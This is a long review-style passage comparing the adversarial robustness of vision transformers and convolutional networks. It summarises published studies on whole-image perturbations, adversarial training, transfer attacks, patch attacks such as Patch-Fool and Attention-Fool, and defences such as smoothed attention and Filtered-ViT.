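We cannot tell from the mathematics of attention whether vision transformers are easier or harder to attack than convolutional networks. Researchers began comparing the two directly in 2021. Some found transformers much more robust to perturbations of the whole image, while others found no difference. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how the models were trained, how much the attacker could change the image and how strong the attack was.

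### Four comparisons from 2021

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reported the largest advantage for transformers. They attacked publicly available models with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet test images. The smallest attack budget was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a brightness level. The models included the small transformer ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-50-type convolutional network, which each classified 77.6% of clean images correctly.

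Bhojanapalli and colleagues let the attacks change each pixel by at most one level and grouped their models by training data. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. Among models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a set about ten times larger, ResNets did better under the single-step fast gradient sign method and transformers under PGD. For models first trained on 300 million images, robustness to the single-step attack depended mainly on model size.

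Transformers and convolutional networks were equally vulnerable at much larger perturbation budgets. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allowed changes of about eight levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, and attacked only images that the model had classified correctly. The version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced the robust accuracy of every transformer and convolutional network to zero.

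In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained the two differently. They trained both DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million, for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two had almost the same accuracy on clean images, 76.8% and 76.9%.

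| Comparison on ImageNet | Budget in brightness levels | Attack | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, public models | 0.26 | AutoAttack | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| Shao and colleagues, same models | 0.77 | AutoAttack | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Bai and colleagues, similar size and data | 0.26 | AutoAttack | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Bai and colleagues, same models | 4 | AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |
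| Mahmood and colleagues, all models | 16 | PGD with variable steps | 0% | 0% |

### Why the results differ

At the smallest attack budget, the transformer's lead was 35 percentage points in Shao and colleagues' comparison and four in Bai and colleagues'. ViT-S/16 had 49 million parameters, about twice as many as the convolutional network it was compared with, and was pretrained on 14 million images. Shao and colleagues justified using public models by arguing that a single training recipe might favour one architecture. Comparing public models is a reasonable way to choose one to use, but it cannot isolate the effect of attention.

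Training alone can change robust accuracy substantially. In Shao and colleagues' test, ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, had a robust accuracy of 39.8%. A version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, reached 59.8%. A version of DeiT-S trained partly to imitate another network scored 43.1%, against 22.1% for the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained. The two DeiT-S scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different numbers of test images, but the gap between them is several times larger than the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50.

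The effect of extra training data is less clear. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it improved robustness. Shao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images. These networks scored 6.5% and 8.1%, while the network trained on ImageNet alone scored 13.2%. The two studies used different methods to train on the extra images, which may explain the disagreement.

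The smallest budget has little practical meaning because an 8-bit image cannot record a change of a quarter of a level, and rounding each pixel to the nearest level would undo it. At the usual four levels, both of Bai and colleagues' models failed completely. A ranking of undefended models therefore depends on a narrow range of budgets in which the models still classify some attacked images correctly.

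A weak attack can also show a difference between models that disappears under a stronger one. In Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet test, a large convolutional network from BiT, a family of ResNets pre-trained on large image sets, kept 60.9% of its correct answers under the fast gradient sign method, while the transformer ViT-L/16 kept 27.9%. PGD reduced both to zero. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used PGD, but with eight steps of one-eighth of a level each. A pixel could reach the one-level limit only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step, so a longer attack might have lowered their figures.

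### Comparisons after adversarial training

Adversarial training allows a more useful comparison, because the models can then classify some images correctly under attacks with a standard budget. Bai and colleagues trained both of their models on single-step attacks with a budget of four levels. At first, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of about 4% under five-step PGD, because its usual training also distorts and mixes images to prevent overfitting, and learning from distorted images and attacks together was too difficult. When they introduced the distortions gradually over the first ten passes through the training data, robust accuracy rose to about 44%.

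After adversarial training, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.4% for ResNet-50. The gap came from the activation function rather than from attention. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, whose slope jumps from zero to one when the input crosses zero, while transformers usually use GELU, whose slope changes smoothly. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 35.5%, equal to that of DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother gradients during adversarial training.

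They did not match every part of the recipe. ResNet-50 kept its own optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's weights, because its adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. Strong image distortions also made its training unstable. When they gave DeiT-S the convolutional network's recipe, its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, close to the original ResNet-50's 32.3%. So the two architectures were about equal under either recipe, although each did worse with a component that didn't suit it.

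Later improvements in training and design had a larger effect than this choice of architecture. The best model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, a convolutional network, scored about 20 points higher in robust accuracy than either of Bai and colleagues' models at the same budget and image size. The models it beat included three transformers. These results do not support the idea that a robust classifier needs attention.

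Convolutional networks have also caught up on robustness that does not involve an attacker. Bai and colleagues had found transformers better at recognising images unlike those in training, such as corrupted or stylised photographs, and attributed this to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks with suitable design elements can outperform transformers on such images.

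### Less reliance on fine detail

Even if attention does not help after adversarial training, Shao and colleagues found that undefended transformers did better than convolutional networks. They suggested that convolutional networks learn to use fine patterns that help with classification but are easy to alter, whereas transformers rely more on coarse structure. If so, perturbations made of fine detail should harm transformers less.

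To test this, Shao and colleagues computed a PGD perturbation for each model and split it into coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG does with small blocks of an image. They then added only the coarse part (the lowest 32 × 32 frequencies out of 224 × 224) or only the fine part (the highest 192 × 192) to the image. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6 levels.

| Model | Coarse part | Fine part | Whole perturbation |
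|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Network of the ResNet-50 type | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The second row is the best evidence for the explanation. This model feeds features from a convolutional network into a transformer. It was more accurate on clean images than ViT-B/16 alone (84.0% against 75.7%) but lost most of the resistance to the fine part, even though its later layers still used attention. Shao and colleagues also visualised the features in each model's first block and found clear edges and lines in the convolutional networks but few in ViT-B/16.

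However, Shao and colleagues optimised the whole perturbation first and filtered it afterwards, so the experiment does not measure how well each model would resist an attacker restricted to fine or coarse patterns. If an attack on a convolutional network consists mostly of fine detail, its coarse part will be weak because little of the perturbation remains after filtering. An attacker who could use only coarse patterns would optimise those, and might do much better.

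ViT-B/16 kept a robust accuracy of at least 33% against either part of the perturbation alone, but only 0.9% against both together. The transformer's lower sensitivity to fine detail therefore gave it little protection once the attacker could use every frequency. This lower sensitivity does suggest that removing fine detail from an image that has already been attacked should help convolutional networks more than transformers, which is relevant to the filter experiments of Aldahdooh and colleagues.

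### Transfer between architectures

If the two architectures rely on different patterns, a perturbation computed on one may fail on the other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations with a budget of one level transferred poorly. Those computed on transformers lowered the accuracy of ResNets by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and those computed on ResNets lowered the accuracy of transformers by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The perturbations for transformers also followed the edges of the image patches, while those for ResNets had no such grid.

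Mahmood and colleagues repeated the test with a budget about 16 times as large. For each pair of models, they ran three attacks and kept the one that transferred best. The table gives that attack's success rate on images that both models had classified correctly.

| Attacker's model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
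| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Attacks transferred between two transformers, or between two ordinary ResNets, nearly nine times in ten. They transferred less reliably across architectures, and worked better from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with single-step attacks. They suggest that an attack on a transformer has to use coarser patterns, which other models are more likely to share, but they did not test this directly.

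Transfer can also be low between two networks without attention. Perturbations from the BiT version of ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time and a larger BiT network 24.9% of the time. Differences in training also seem to affect transfer.

A single perturbation may still fool both models even when transfer between them is low. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that picks at random between a transformer and a BiT network for each image. On ImageNet, perturbations computed on the transformer fooled the BiT network 26.3% of the time. An attacker whose perturbations always fool the transformer would therefore succeed on average (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of the time, which seems to leave robust accuracy of about 37%.

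They then designed an adaptive attack that adds the gradients of both models at each step, giving more weight to the parts of the image that the transformer attends to. It succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. The transfer figures had been low because the attacker chose to optimise against one model at a time.

The combination did help against attackers without access to gradients. Under an attack that sent up to 10,000 queries per image, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 32.1 percentage points higher than a single model's. But this attack works by comparing the outputs from successive queries, and random selection can make those outputs inconsistent. An attacker who repeated each query and took the most common output might do better.

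### Global mixing of patches

Transformers also differ from convolutional networks in that every layer mixes information from all patches. This might make them harder to mislead with local patterns.

Two of the models Shao and colleagues tested help separate the effect of global mixing from that of attention. MLP-Mixer combines information from all patches, but with learned weights that do not depend on the image. Under AutoAttack with the smallest budget, its robust accuracy was 34.5%, not far below that of ViT-B/16 and above the 21.6% of the best convolutional network. Swin-S uses attention, but only within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Its robust accuracy was 7.9%, lower than that of most of the convolutional networks.

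These results support global mixing over attention as the explanation, but only weakly, because the models also differed in training and patch size. Swin-S, for instance, starts with patches four pixels wide instead of 16. In Bai and colleagues' more closely matched test, ResNet-50 caught up with DeiT-S without any global mixing in its individual layers.

The way a model divides an image can create weaknesses. Bhojanapalli and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 16 pixels in each direction, counting an attack as successful if any combination they tried changed the model's answer. Transformers with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. A 16-pixel shift moves an object by half the width of a 32-pixel patch and changes which parts of it share a token.

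### Whether transformers ignore irrelevant regions

The hypothesis about attention assumes that transformers ignore much of the image. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested what transformers disregard, though without an attacker, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They compared two families of transformers, ViT and Swin, with two families of convolutional networks, BiT and ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's designers borrowed many features from transformers, but not attention.

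In one experiment, each training image had two parts, a handwritten digit and a photograph, and either was enough to identify the class. For example, the digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. After training, Pinto and colleagues replaced either the photograph or the digit with a random one. Replacing the photograph barely affected most models, and the least accurate still scored 95.7%. Replacing the digit reduced the accuracy of all 13 models to between 48% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

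Attention maps showed that ViT-B/16 focused on the digit in its later layers. Like the convolutional networks, it had learned to ignore much of the image, even though the ignored parts also contained useful evidence. An attacker would gain little by changing the photograph and would need to alter only the digit, because the models ignored the evidence that could have corrected the answer.

In a second experiment, Pinto and colleagues tested the networks on real objects with new backgrounds. Accuracy was lower when the background came from a random class than when it came from another image of the same class, by 4.0 to 4.5 percentage points for transformers, 2.9 to 3.6 for ConvNeXt and 4.5 to 7.0 for BiT. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, therefore did slightly better than the transformers, so attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for ignoring a misleading background. Changing the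 limits on the attacker can also change the ranking, and some attacks confined to a few patches reverse it.

### Attention designed to cancel irrelevant context

Standard attention gives every patch a positive weight, so a more selective version might come closer to the hypothesis. Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts one from the other:

output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

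Subtracting one set of attention weights from the other should largely cancel the weight that irrelevant content receives in both, leaving the model focused on useful content. The number λ controls the strength of the subtraction; it usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that subtraction can also amplify a perturbation. Suppose a small change to the image affects A₁ and A₂ by equal amounts. If both move in the same direction, the difference A₁ − 0.8A₂ moves only 0.2 times as far as A₁. If they move in opposite directions, it moves 1.8 times as far. In general, the factor is

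√(1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos θ)

where ρ is the sensitivity of A₂ divided by that of A₁, and θ is the angle between their gradients. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposing gradients, because the two sets must respond differently to the same regions for the subtraction to sharpen the result. They found such gradients often in trained models, especially in those with a single attention layer.

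Single-layer models with differential attention were more vulnerable than those with standard attention on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of one level, the attack success rate rose from 41% to 85% as the starting value of λ increased from 0.5 to 0.8, then fell to 42% at 0.95. That fall does not follow from the formula, since stronger subtraction should amplify opposing changes even more. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that very strong subtraction cancels too much.

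With more layers, differential attention became more robust than standard attention at a small attack budget of one level, but at four levels attacks succeeded at high rates on both. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the benefit to cancellation repeated from layer to layer. Their theory compares two growth factors, each raised to the power of the number of layers. If the factors stay fixed, the larger one is larger at every depth, so the ranking can reverse only if the average sensitivity or cancellation per layer changes as the model gets deeper.

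Takahashi and colleagues ran white-box attacks (PGD, AutoAttack and another gradient attack) on the models with differential attention, but they did not design an attack to target the subtraction. The standard attacks establish a weakness where they succeed, but the apparent advantage of deeper models at one level still needs to be tested with a tailored attack.

### Attention spread more evenly

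*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) changes attention in almost the opposite way. In standard attention, the score between a query and a key depends on the angle between them and on both their lengths, so a patch with a very long key can draw attention from many other patches at once. QUEST divides each key by its length, so a patch can no longer gain attention through a long key. The length of the query still controls how sharply a token concentrates its attention.

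The change made attention less dependent on a single part of the image. In a photograph of several macaws, a standard model concentrated on a few birds near the top and misclassified the image after the researchers covered that area with noise. The QUEST model attended more evenly to the birds and still classified the image correctly.

QUEST gave only a small benefit against attacks. Govindarajan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer, and a nominal budget of one level. Robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 45.3% under PGD and from 26.6% to 27.3% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 72.5% to 73.3%. If both models had kept the same share of their correct classifications under AutoAttack, the higher clean accuracy alone would have added about 0.3 percentage points, less than half of the 0.7-point gain.

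The test may also have been weaker than expected for its budget. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, AutoAttack reduced a larger DeiT transformer to 3.7% accuracy at 0.77 levels, a smaller budget than Govindarajan and colleagues used, so 26.6% is higher than expected for an undefended ViT-Tiny. As with differential attention, the attacks were standard, with no part designed for the new mechanism, and the models had no adversarial training.

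### Robust CLIP models and blank regions

Adversarial training can change what attention does. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the image encoder of standard CLIP with versions that other researchers had made more robust by training them further on attacked images. They replaced parts of the standard encoder with the corresponding parts of a robust one, starting at the input, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of four levels.

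On Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the standard encoder had a robust accuracy of zero. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into tokens raised it to 55.0%, and replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. The new token layer responded more to coarse patterns and less to fine ones. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' explanation, although here adversarial training, not the transformer design, caused the difference.

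The first attention layer had changed in a less expected way. In standard CLIP, its attention roughly followed the outlines and textures of objects, but in the robust model it focused on bright, blank areas, often in the background. The layer's output in the robust model also barely depended on the image. Nie and colleagues compared the layer's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction, was 0.95 in the robust model and 0.37 in the standard one.

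The layer ignored its input in the sense that it produced almost the same output for everything, while the residual connection carried the image past it to later layers. The hypothesis about attention instead describes a layer that selects the object and discards the background. Nie and colleagues suggest that white areas are useful because a small perturbation has little relative effect on very bright pixels. A simpler possibility is that any stable reference would work, since an attacker gains little from a layer whose output hardly changes.

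To test the mechanism, researchers left standard CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly and replaced the first attention layer's output with its fixed response to a white image. Across 16 image sets, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 48.4%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. A related version, with a fixed response learned from 2,000 attacked images, reached 57.2%.

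These figures are hard to accept as white-box results. Nie and colleagues describe the attacks and budgets but don't make clear which model supplied the gradients. One of the adversarially trained encoders they used for comparison averaged 49.6% accuracy on clean images, 48.7% under PGD at one level and 48.4% at four. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-S fell from 66.5% to 40.3% under PGD at four levels. The encoder's small loss, almost the same at every budget, is more typical of a transfer attack, like the one that barely affected Mądry and colleagues' network.

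If the perturbations came from standard CLIP, the attacks were non-adaptive and the experiment shows only that the modified encoders resist perturbations made for a different encoder. Neither a blur nor a fixed vector hides the model's gradients, so an attacker could optimise through both. Nie and colleagues measured the change in the first attention layer on unperturbed images, so the source of the perturbations affects only the estimate of how much that change contributes to robustness.

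Training on images degraded by ordinary blur or noise, rather than by an attacker, has a narrower effect. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use "adversarial" to describe this ordinary blur and random noise. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with one kind of damage at a time. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely improved it on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur.

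Gao and colleagues did not optimise any perturbation against their models, so their results do not measure robustness to adversarial attacks, adaptive or not. The results are still relevant to the explanation based on fine detail. A transformer that has learned to recognise blurred objects can use coarse structure when nothing else is available. It may still respond to fine detail when that is present, and an attacker can still use that detail.

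## Attacks confined to a few patches

Attacking one small patch is a better test of whether attention ignores irrelevant regions than perturbing the whole image, which changes the object as well as the background. When a transformer divides an image into 196 patches and the attacker alters only one, in a corner away from the object, the model should lose almost no accuracy if it ignores irrelevant regions. The test is also demanding, because the attacker can set the patch's pixels freely, which makes it easier to draw attention there.

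### Damaged squares and adversarial squares

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared accidental damage to square patches with deliberate attacks on the same kind of patch. They used one training recipe for two pairs of ImageNet models, with the models in each pair similar in size and accuracy. DeiT-small and ResNet-50 classified 79.9% and 78.8% of clean images correctly, and the smaller DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 classified 72.2% and 69.4%.

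To imitate accidental damage, Gu and colleagues applied 15 common kinds of image corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each matching one of the transformer's patches. For the attacks, they chose one to four such squares and optimised their pixels over up to 10,000 gradient steps. The table gives the share of images that each model got wrong, out of those that both models in its pair had classified correctly.

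| Change to the image | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 damaged squares | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96 damaged squares | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| All 196 squares damaged | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| 1 adversarial square | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 adversarial squares | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 adversarial squares | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

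Damage to a sixth of the image changed fewer than 2% of DeiT-small's correct answers, while a single adversarial square covering 0.5% of the image changed 61.5% of them. The transformers were more robust than the convolutional networks to every amount of damage in the table, but less robust to every attack.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. They combined the attention weights from all layers into a map of how much each patch contributed to the answer. The transformer gave damaged squares little weight, even when they covered the object. When the square was adversarial, some of the attention moved to it.

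The adversarial square did not dominate the gradients, which Gu and colleagues could compute for both architectures. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the square in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. The square accounted for 2.0% of DeiT-small's total gradient, about four times its share of the area. Gu and colleagues' explanation assumes that the square receives nearly all the attention. These figures don't support that assumption, but they don't rule it out, because a gradient is not an attention weight.

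The position of the square mattered much less for transformers than for convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues found that one adversarial square fooled ResNet-18 17% of the time near a corner and 60% near the centre. For DeiT-tiny, the rate was roughly 45% to 75% across the whole image. ResNet-18 was still weakest at the centre when the object was in a corner, and DeiT-tiny was still about equally weak everywhere when the object was in the middle. This is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis about attention, because attacking a square of background worked about as well as attacking a square of the object.

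Results from two other models suggest that the weakness comes from attention that spans the whole image. MLP-Mixer, which mixes information from all patches without attention, had an attack success rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet-50. Swin, which uses attention only within small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. In Shao and colleagues' tests on whole-image perturbations, by contrast, ViT-B/16 was far more robust than Swin-S.

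A shared training recipe also matters when comparing models under patch attacks. When Gu and colleagues added two normalisation techniques to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the success rate of a one-patch attack rose from 35.9% to 71.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

These attacks also depended heavily on the square's exact position and on the image it was optimised for. After Gu and colleagues had optimised a square for one image, moving it by a single pixel cut its success rate on DeiT-small to 0.3%. The rate was 8.4% when they moved it by exactly one patch width, and 2.1% when they pasted it into another image. Squares optimised out of line with the patch grid succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for aligned squares, but this was still higher than the rate for the convolutional network. An attacker who can edit the digital file and compute the model's gradients could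 use such a square. It would be much harder to use as a printed sticker, because the camera angle changes the alignment.

### Smoothing the attention weights

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed smoothed attention, which divides all attention scores by a temperature T, slightly greater than 1, before applying softmax. This makes the weights more even. In the earlier softmax example, raising one patch's score by about 7.5 gave it 90% of the attention. At T = 1.3, the highest temperature they tried, the same increase gives it 62%.

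Smoothing reduced the attack success rate on both DeiT models and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. But smoothing does not limit how much attention a patch can gain. In the same example, an attacker who raises the score by 9.7 instead of 7.5 gets the patch back to 90% of the attention. Gu and colleagues do not describe an attack designed for the smoothed model, so their results may overstate the benefit.

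*PatchGuard* (2025), a study of transformers that detect abnormalities in images, also favours spreading attention out. It argues mathematically that an attacker needs a smaller perturbation when each token attends to only a few others. In an experiment on brain scans, PGD did less damage on images where the model spread its attention more widely. This is compatible with Yudin and colleagues' finding that firmly concentrated attention is hard to shift, because an attacker who alters the patch that receives the attention can change the output without shifting any attention weights.

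### Density and strength of the perturbation

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for perturbations to which transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. They had noticed that ordinary PGD, when limited to very small changes across the whole image, barely changed a transformer's attention maps. Their attack alters one patch freely. It picks the patch that receives the most attention from the others, then optimises its pixels to cause an error and attract more attention.

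On 2,500 ImageNet images, altering one patch reduced robust accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S (the same design as DeiT-small) and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were much closer to each other, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. These attacks optimised only for errors. Adding the attention objective lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%, so most of the damage came from being able to alter a whole patch. The choice of patch also mattered little for the transformer, as Gu and colleagues found. With a random patch, robust accuracy was still only 7.4% for DeiT-S but rose to 31.6% for ResNet-50.

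Fu and colleagues then limited either the number of pixels the attacker could change or the size of each change, and either limit could reverse the ranking.

| Perturbation | Robust accuracy of DeiT-S | Robust accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the image's pixels, all in one patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, all in one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, spread over 16 patches | 1.4% | 1.2% |
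| 0.5% of the pixels, spread over any patches | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 8 levels per pixel | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 32 levels | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 128 levels | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One whole patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, 0.5% of the pixels is about 250, nearly enough to fill one patch. The transformer was weaker than the convolutional network when the attacker altered that many pixels in a single patch, but stronger when the altered pixels were scattered over the image. This is probably because a few altered pixels move a patch's token only slightly, whereas control of a whole patch lets the attacker move its token almost anywhere. The transformer then passes that token to every other part of the image.

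The transformer's advantage against faint perturbations is less certain than its weakness against strong ones. Fu and colleagues used publicly available models that had been trained differently. When Gu and colleagues limited the attack on one patch to eight levels, it fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%, so the transformer had no advantage in that matched pair. In both studies, the transformer was weaker when the attacker could change the pixels freely.

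An earlier study, *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021), had similar results but used only 300 images. After an attack on the single patch with the largest gradients, robust accuracy was 13.6% for a ViT, 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. With so few images, the gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is too small to be reliable, but ResNet-101's lead is large enough. When the altered squares were smaller than a transformer patch, transformers did at least as well as ResNets, which fits Fu and colleagues' results on density.

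The two studies have opposite results on whether DeiT or ResNet-50 better withstands faint changes to several patches. With five patches altered slightly, Joshi and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 6.3% for DeiT and 31.2% for ResNet-50. With four patches and a limit of eight levels, Fu and colleagues measured 28.3% for DeiT-S and 15.0% for ResNet-50. Joshi and colleagues give their limit as one level in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the size of the limit.

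Adversarial training on faint whole-image perturbations also gives some protection against patches. Fu and colleagues trained the smallest DeiT and ResNet-18 this way with a budget of four levels. Under a one-patch attack, robust accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.5% for the transformer and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18, nearly closing the gap between the two models. With two patches, the transformer still had lower robust accuracy, at 6.3% compared with 11.6% for ResNet-18.

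### Moving one key towards the queries

Ordinary gradient attacks can understate how vulnerable attention is. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Give Me Your Attention* by looking at the queries and keys. In a trained vision transformer, the queries in a layer often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. An attacker who moves one key towards the queries raises that key's attention score with nearly all of them. Most tokens then attend to the attacker's patch and receive little information from the rest of the image. If the queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries would take it further from others.

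Training seems to make this easier. Lovisotto and colleagues measured how much the matrices that produce queries and keys can amplify a change in a token. In the first layer of ViT-B, the maximum amplification was about 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. A modest change in one token can therefore cause a large change in its scores.

PGD tends to miss this weakness. Altering a token changes an attention layer's output through both the token's value and the attention weights. In most layers, the gradient through the weights was typically 20 to 30 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD works mainly on the values. Lovisotto and colleagues avoided this gradient masking by adding an objective that directly raises the pre-softmax attention scores.

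This attack, called Attention-Fool, was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16-by-16-pixel square in the top left corner. The table gives robust accuracy. The momentum version of PGD averages the gradient over successive steps, which often makes the search more effective.

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-B at 384 px | DeiT-B | DeiT-B at 384 px | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
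| PGD | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% | 55.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.0% |
| Momentum and attention objective | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% | – |

Momentum alone accounts for much of the decline. The attention objective made the most difference for ViT-B at 384 pixels, where the square covers only 0.17% of the image. It made hardly any difference for DeiT-B at the same resolution.

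A corner is also the patch position that most favours a convolutional network. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the square to the centre, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers' figures changed much less. DeiT-B at 384 pixels was then more robust than ResNet-50, with a robust accuracy of at least 42%, although the square covered a smaller share of DeiT-B's input.

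The effect was larger on DETR, an object detector that passes features from a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. On 100 images, one version of DETR scored 54.4 without an attack. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner, reduced the score to 31.8 with the ordinary objective and to 2.1 with the attention objective added. The scores excluded objects that the patch mostly covered, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the image. The other three versions of DETR scored between 4.2 and 21.0 under the combined attack.

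Lovisotto and colleagues also tested whether capturing attention alone was enough. They optimised a patch only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, ignoring the detector's output, and the score again fell to 2.1. Then, in images attacked with the combined objective, they replaced the one targeted token with its version from the clean image, and the score rose from 2.1 to 48.9. After the ordinary attack, the same replacement raised it only from 31.8 to 33.4. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it identifies a single token as the cause of nearly all the missed detections.

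Researchers have since extended these attacks to other forms of attention. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack on deformable attention, in which each token gathers information from a few locations that the model selects. One patch redirects those selections towards a second patch, which contains the adversarial pattern. The paper also introduces an attack that disrupts a detector's attention with a faint perturbation of the whole image and no patch.

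### Defences that suppress suspicious pixels or tokens

If an attack works through a few tokens, a defender could try to find and suppress them. An attacker who knows about the defence can respond with a patch that is less effective but evades detection.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) suppresses suspicious pixels with a median filter. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, giving more weight to pixels that are nearby, similar in colour or important according to an attention map. It uses windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and combines the results. A transformer then classifies many copies of the filtered image, each showing only a small part of it, and a vote over its predictions decides the answer. Since a small patch appears in only some of the copies, it can affect only some of the votes.

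Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% on ImageNet against four adversarial patches, each covering 1% of the image. Smoothed-ViT, which uses the same voting method without the filter, had 31.2%. Against one such patch, Filtered-ViT had 53.2% and Smoothed-ViT had 43.8%.

Khanal and colleagues placed the patches in the corners of the image and report no attack optimised through the filter, so the 46.3% applies to an attacker who does not know about the filter. An attacker who does know about it could exploit two weaknesses. First, a patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, so for roughly half of its pixels even the largest window contains only patch. There the filter can smooth the pattern but cannot recover the image underneath. Second, the filter gives more weight to pixels that receive attention, so a patch that draws attention has more influence on the filter's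 output.

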